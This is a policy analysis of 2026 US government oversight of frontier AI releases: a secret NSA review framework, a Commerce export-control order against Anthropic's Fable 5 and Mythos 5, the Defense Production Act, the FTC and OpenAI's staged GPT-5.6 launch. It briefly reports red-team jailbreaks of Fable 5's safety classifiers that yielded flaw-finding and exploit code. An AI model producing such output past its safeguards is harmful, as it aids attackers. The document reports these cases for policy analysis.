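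Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (4 August 2026).

| Question | The published order | The framework and briefing, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those whose hacking ability passes a threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
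| What about open-weight models? | No mention | Outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on them after release |
| How finished should the model be? | No mention | As close to public release as possible |
| Who carries out the review? | "The Federal Government" | Officials from several offices |
| How will the government protect the model? | "Appropriate" safeguards | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
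| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and the government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

The definition of a covered model seems to have become broader and vaguer. The order refers only to hacking ability, while the framework's phrase "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The classified threshold may be more precise, but in that case a company would still have to ask officials whether its model is covered.

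The preference for nearly finished models makes the test results more relevant to customers, because a late version is more like the one they will use. But it leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find, especially if the developer also wants to give trusted partners early access.

The sentence about limits on "employees" doesn't specify whose employees it means. Nolan took them to be the developer's own staff, who would lose some access to their model while the government reviewed it. That would be a major concession, because AI companies use their unreleased models heavily in their own work. But the sentence may well refer to government staff, since the order requires safeguards against insiders in connection with government access.

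The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave one of the few public hints about what came next. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba told a conference in Maryland on 27 August, adding that the leading developers were having many conversations about it. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things, from using a model through the developer's own service to running it inside a government system or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so the remarks didn't show that the programme had started.

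In September the NSA was still helping to implement the order, according to Defense One (2026). The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on its absence, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*. Between those dates, six companies went to the White House and signed separate safety commitments that centre on independent audits and internal controls. Conner wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

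### The objections and the administration's reasons

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to the secret threshold on the day the order was signed. A company can't see the NSA's benchmark or contest the result. According to Breaking Defense, Koopman wrote that a company can decline the program but not the label.

This is true of any model the NSA can already use, but less true of an unreleased one, because the NSA would have little to test without the developer's help. The label also has no legal consequences under the order, but it could have consequences elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service compared covered models to lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses and are subject to international export controls. Anyone who wanted to restrict a model's export could cite an official finding that it is unusually good at hacking.

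There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. CAISI keeps its own programming test private, and realistic hacking tests may reveal methods of attack. The case for keeping the terms of access secret is weaker, because an attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts, whether the developer may withdraw, or which agencies see the results. The administration has given little explanation for withholding these terms, and the White House declined to comment to Axios. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained that the public won't learn the criteria for an evaluation or the reasoning behind its result.

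Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside the agency with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have an advantage over many private testers because they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking.

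The NSA also has an interest in the models as a user. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A developer might reasonably want to know whether a model it submits for testing could be used for such work. The order calls for limits on use, but these would be in the unpublished framework. Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

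The secrecy also creates a business problem for smaller companies. A company that missed the briefing may have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. Its larger competitors have read them and can plan their launches around them, and at least three had a chance to influence the draft. The harm may be small for now, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced models, but it would grow as those companies caught up. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

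People disagree about whether leaving out open-weight models helps or hurts their developers. These developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", Nolan reported. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the government hoped to make American open models the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

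The exclusion is hard to defend as a security policy, because early testing matters most for models that developers can't recall. Officials could have invited the American companies that publish weights, even though Chinese developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models.

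Cairncross also gave the administration's main reason for avoiding regulation. He argued that a set of rules would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly to problems. AI does change too fast for detailed technical rules in a statute to be a good idea. That is a good argument for a framework that officials can revise, but they could revise a published one just as easily.

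Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank sceptical of regulation, believes the administration is building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Sacks feared something similar in May. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which suggests that at least some participants have reasons to take part beyond getting a free security test.

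Other critics think the framework is too weak. The Congressional Research Service noted that it could leave gaps if major developers decline, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Both complaints may be right, but about different companies. A company that sells to federal agencies, or has just seen the government restrict a competitor's model, may feel it has to take part, while one with neither concern could ignore the framework.

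The best evidence against Thierer's view would be a large developer openly declining a review without consequences. As long as the terms and the list of participants stay secret, outsiders might not notice if that happened.

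## The export control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. The department used older export powers, which sections 3(c) and 5(a) of the executive order had left intact. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. The department's order did not require a test, but the dispute ended partly through a government test of Anthropic's safeguards.

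### What governments had tested before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic's launch post said that when a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Mythos 5 lacked the protection against hacking requests, so Anthropic offered it only to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in its Project Glasswing.

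According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic didn't say how many of those hours were the governments', or which American agency took part. The agency was probably CAISI, given its agreement with the company.

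A person close to Anthropic went further and told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials don't seem to have confirmed this. No agency had formal power to approve releases, so "approval" probably meant that officials had seen the results and raised no objection. Even so, Anthropic had already done much of what developers are expected to do in a voluntary review, and it still received the order three days later.

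### The letter of 12 June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

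Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported both this claim and Anthropic's account, which was that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a *Politico* report that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The Reuters source seems to date the administration's first contact to 12 June. If so, Anthropic had only hours to answer the informal request before a legal order replaced it.

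The order arrived at 5:21 pm, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover.

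Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter but disagreed about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Both readings are defensible, because Lutnick named a type of risk by invoking a rule about diversion to military intelligence but apparently offered no facts to show the risk was real.

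### How export controls cover someone inside the United States

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Lutnick's letter covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in Cyber Security News.

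A company can also export technology without sending it abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exists because people who learn how a technology works can take that knowledge home. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covered Anthropic's engineers on work visas but not those with green cards.

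Suppose a hospital in Ohio has three analysts who use Fable 5: an American, a Canadian with a green card and a Canadian on a work visa. If using the model counts as receiving it, Anthropic needs a licence only for the analyst on the work visa. But Anthropic may see only that requests come from the hospital's account, not which analyst sent them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients about this problem in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), noting that a company's software may automatically send foreign employees' requests to a controlled model.

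BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. But Kessler testified that they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, and that this one had no interagency review.

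Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

### Whether the law allowed it

Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public, that the order had a plausible legal framework. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, which showed that Lutnick had relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

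Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation is about particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order also covered Britons and Canadians. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The statute also has a procedural problem. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters may resolve the problem with the regulation, but it doesn't obviously resolve the one with the statute.

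The harder question is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein pointed out that the controls might apply to the model's weights, to its answers, or to any use of it.

Export controls are easiest to apply to a model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but none of its customers. It might also have locked out researchers whom the company needed to fix the safeguards.

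A more creative theory is that the models' answers count as technology under the export regulations, which define it as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Working attack code might conceivably qualify. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models and didn't single out any kind of answer. Mayer Brown also noted that he didn't identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly needed for.

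That leaves use of the model, which is what the order stopped. BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. That January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

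Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy American models by collecting large numbers of their answers and training on them, which Anthropic itself has complained about. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model from its answers should make providing those answers one.

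*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's side. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock the model's hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This explains well why officials would want such a power. It does much less to show that a customer who types a question has received any technology, and the critics are more persuasive on that point.

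No court seems to have decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, The Next Web reported. The company mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably removed most of the court's reason to rule.

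### How dangerous the weakness was

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it disproportionate. It said no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so requiring every developer to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic also objected to the process. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

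Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It also tested whether eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit, and all of them could. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result, but its claim is specific, and the government could have rebutted it by publishing its evidence. Security experts largely sided with Anthropic. More than 80 had signed an open letter against the restrictions by 15 June, and the number soon passed 125.

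Sacks described the same weakness as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler said only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The non-profit Center for AI Safety made a better case for intervention than either official. Its *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered the unprotected model too dangerous for general release. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards, and officials had some reason to worry that a method for exposing minor flaws might be extended to serious ones.

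That argument doesn't explain why the order covered only Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quoted a security researcher who was less sympathetic. The researcher thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect to be taken at its word.

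The jailbreak doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5 either, since its approved users already had access to its hacking abilities and didn't need a jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) suggests another reason. Officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would fit a rule about foreign military intelligence much better than a flaw in Fable 5's filters does. It also suggests that officials had two separate worries and put both into one letter.

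### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, that it could again supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 organisations, all American. The list was not published with the news. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

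So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could check a list of companies but not the general public. For Fable 5, they had to rely on the safeguards.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI then tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic wrote that its researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The administration says it doesn't license models, but Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude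 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

It is difficult to say how much CAISI's test mattered. Lutnick is unlikely to have lifted the controls after a bad result, but a good one may not have been enough. His letter also relied on three commitments by Anthropic, listed in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

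When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before the order, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. But if CAISI thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its reported verdict gives the order little support. Perhaps CAISI hadn't finished assessing them by 12 June, or senior officials weighed its findings differently, or Anthropic overstated CAISI's verdict in its one-sentence summary. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results, and neither the Amazon report nor the government's risk assessment seems to be public.

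### Whether a review is still voluntary after this

The four questions about who asked, in what form, and with what consequences have different answers at different points in the episode.

| Step | Who asked | Written instrument | If Anthropic refused | Power to stop access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before 9 June | Probably CAISI, and UK AISI | Probably the standing agreements | No legal penalty | None under the agreements |
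| Request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Administration officials | None known | No legal penalty, but the order followed | None in the request itself |
| Order of 12 June | Commerce Secretary | "Is informed" letter | Criminal and civil penalties | Yes for foreign persons, and in practice for everyone |
| CAISI's test of the safeguards | Not disclosed | None published | No known penalty, but the controls might have stayed | Yes, through the order already in force |
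| Tests of later models | The government, under Anthropic's commitments | Letter of 30 June, with undisclosed terms | Commerce might reimpose the licence requirement | Commerce reserved it |

Spencer Fane argues that the episode makes the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, similarly thinks that the United States runs a licensing regime while denying it. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so a developer that turns down a CAISI test knows that BIS can issue an export control order. The order's legal basis was weak, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position can't leave its best product switched off while a court considers what "release" means. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to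 approved partners.

The order controlled access and did not demand a test. Anthropic could have complied indefinitely by denying foreigners access, without showing anyone another model. The choice of target also suggests that Commerce was not trying to punish companies that avoid testing. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch. Meta still had no agreement with CAISI, and there is no sign that it received a letter.

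That was a strong reply in June, but Kessler weakened it the following month by openly linking the possible use of export controls to a company's avoiding the route in the executive order. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler answered that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" of any company that avoids that route, and that the industry now knows this, S&P Global reported.

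Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The company has publicly promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. If that promise is among the commitments Lutnick meant, Anthropic could lose its foreign customers by refusing a test. The detailed terms are secret, and Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no appeal procedure.

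No published rule makes it an offence to decline a test, and Commerce would still need a national security reason to issue a new letter. Future reviews are therefore voluntary in law, but companies are under informal pressure to accept them because the government has made an on-the-record threat to the whole industry and a written one to Anthropic. CAISI's test in June came closest to being compulsory, because Anthropic could hardly refuse it while Fable 5 was off the market.

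The threat works best against companies that host their own models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) noted that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions, because controlling a model achieves little once its weights are published. Officials would have to send the developer of such a model a letter before release, when they might know little about the model unless the developer had already let them test it.

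## Other US powers and informal pressure

Export controls let the Commerce Department keep a model from foreign customers, but no published rule lets it use them to demand a test. Officials have also used other federal powers on AI companies. They have used the Defense Production Act to make developers file reports, government buyers can stop buying from a supplier, and the consumer protection agency can question executives under oath. But officials are not known to have used any of these powers to get a government test of an unreleased model. In June 2026, they got OpenAI to restrict a major release just by asking.

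### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but it also lets the president collect information from companies, and President Biden used that power for AI. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one.

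The definition covered large general-purpose models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected both from theft, and the results of their red-team tests.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce chose a better measure. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and real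 training runs are much slower. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth of the threshold. The rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, and a company could have to report before it had a model to test.

The administration began applying the requirement at the end of January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But NIST had not yet written a common standard for the tests, so companies reported whatever they had measured in their own way. That September, Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. Commerce doesn't appear to have published the reports it received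 or a list of the companies that filed them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as Axios noted, ending a reporting duty that had lasted about a year. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever got in the way of American AI dominance. Agencies that couldn't do that immediately were to grant every available exemption.

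Even at its strongest, this power was much weaker than Buchanan's remark suggests. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to describe the results of any red-teaming it "has conducted" on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events. Section 4.2 didn't require companies to run these tests, so a company that hadn't run any had no results to report.

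A company could also report honestly on weak tests. Suppose a developer gives its model 40 hacking challenges, allows one attempt at each, and reports that the model solved eight. A government tester might allow ten attempts, supply better tools and find that the same model solves 25. The developer would have met its legal duty with a true report, but officials who relied on it would badly underestimate the model. Testing with too little effort usually isn't a crime, as lying to the government is. Officials who have only a report also can't ask the model new questions, test it without safeguards, or use private tests the developer has never seen, like CAISI's PortBench.

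The Act is broader than Biden's use of it. Section 705 lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property" as well as demand records, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A government lawyer could argue that testing a model is a way of inspecting the company's property. That argument is not absurd, but it has a serious weakness, because the inspection power exists to help the president administer the Act. The Act is mostly about securing supplies for national defence, and critics already thought Biden had stretched it to cover routine reports. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only let the president inspect the model, not delay its release.

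### Government purchasing

Governments, like any customer, can refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a test. Axios reported that in May 2026 the White House's cyber office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Such a test would be a condition of sale, so a developer could decline it, give up sales to those governments and still release the model to everyone else.

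The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials can go further than declining to buy. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models and had little to do with testing. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Officials reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to get the model on their own terms. In early March 2026, the Pentagon instead declared the company a "supply chain risk".

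That label comes from procurement laws meant to stop adversaries from using suppliers to sabotage or spy on government systems. It bars a company from certain contracts, and other contractors may have to stop using the company's products in their Pentagon work. It doesn't stop the company from releasing a model or selling it to the public.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked one version of the designation and Trump's instruction that all agencies stop using the company's products. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Together, these interim rulings left Anthropic able to work with civilian agencies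 but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

By early May, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, according to Axios. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was soon trying out Mythos. The government has little leverage as a buyer when it badly wants a company's product. Still, the designation arose from a dispute over contract terms with a company that had let the government test its models for more than a year. A developer thinking of refusing a test would have to consider whether that could provoke a similar response.

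### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

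These demands are compulsory. A company may ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw one, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The FTC can therefore probably obtain a developer's unpublished test results and question the people who produced them. In that respect it has more power than CAISI.

The FTC mainly investigates what a company has already done or claimed, and developers don't need its clearance before a launch. The law lets it demand "tangible things", so its lawyers could conceivably ask for access to a model as evidence, but the demands reported in October were for documents and testimony.

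Consumer law could also give voluntary promises some force. If a developer told customers that government experts test every major model before launch, and quietly skipped a test, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. Because the offence would be the false claim, a developer that had never made the promise, or that openly announced it was ending the practice, would have little to fear. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

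### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The clearest confirmed case of officials asking a company to hold back a model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A source told CNN that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, CNN report in Egypt Independent, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in *The Information* cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

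OpenAI publicly confirmed the restriction on 26 June. About 20 partners got access to Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after the administration reviewed them. Stan (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

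OpenAI complied with the White House's request to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, but objected to it. The company argued that keeping the model from ordinary users, software developers and security teams would leave critical infrastructure more exposed, and that government vetting shouldn't become the industry's default, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* reported that OpenAI also opposed making government previews a permanent requirement.

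The preview is better described as "ad hoc" and "informal pressure" than as part of the June executive order, which is how Constantin treated it. It resembles the order's trusted-partner stage, but the framework wasn't ready yet, and Altman described officials approving customers one at a time, not a joint choice of partners.

The pressure came mostly from the timing. NBC Palm Springs reported that officials regarded GPT-5.6 as equal to the Anthropic models that Commerce had restricted two weeks earlier. One of those models, Fable 5, was still off the market on 26 June. Officials did not need to mention export controls to OpenAI. By agreeing, OpenAI kept control of its launch and reached the public in under two weeks, while Anthropic had its newest product off the market for nearly three. A sensible company would probably have made the same choice even if it thought the government had no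 legal power to stop the launch.

There may be other cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models or any sources. The models might be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the claim adds little. If they are models the public has never heard of, officials have been using something close to a veto, which no published document gives them.

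### The NSA and research on encryption

In the autumn of 2026 the pressure extended to research as well as releases. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. According to VandeHei, Google had made similar but less extensive progress, and the conversations with the NSA and CAISI had been going on since the summer. The companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but they hadn't done so.

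On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA reportedly made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One reason for the request, according to VandeHei, was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

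On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If the agency asked for a small, secure team to take over the research, a company might well call that a pause while the agency called it a security measure.

The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). It announced no pause and didn't mention a request for one. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This looks very much like a reply to a request to pause,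 so perhaps the companies accepted the secrecy but declined to pause.

It would have been odd for this government to want a complete pause, because that would have ended one kind of pre-release testing. The companies explained that they test their models' cryptographic abilities "to learn what they can do before we release them". The NSA would have been asking developers not to find out whether their models could break encryption, while running a programme to find out whether they could break into networks. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, because a mathematical attack on widely used encryption could be enormously more valuable to a thief than a score on a hacking test.

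Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a statement the same day that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed that one-page document in September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described its commitments as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) pointed out. An intelligence chief can publicly bring up a moral commitment when a company is deciding whether to agree to something else, even though nobody can sue the company for breaking it.

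### When persuasion becomes coercion

American law limits how much officials may pressure private parties, at least where speech is involved. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had in theory been free to ignore the notices.

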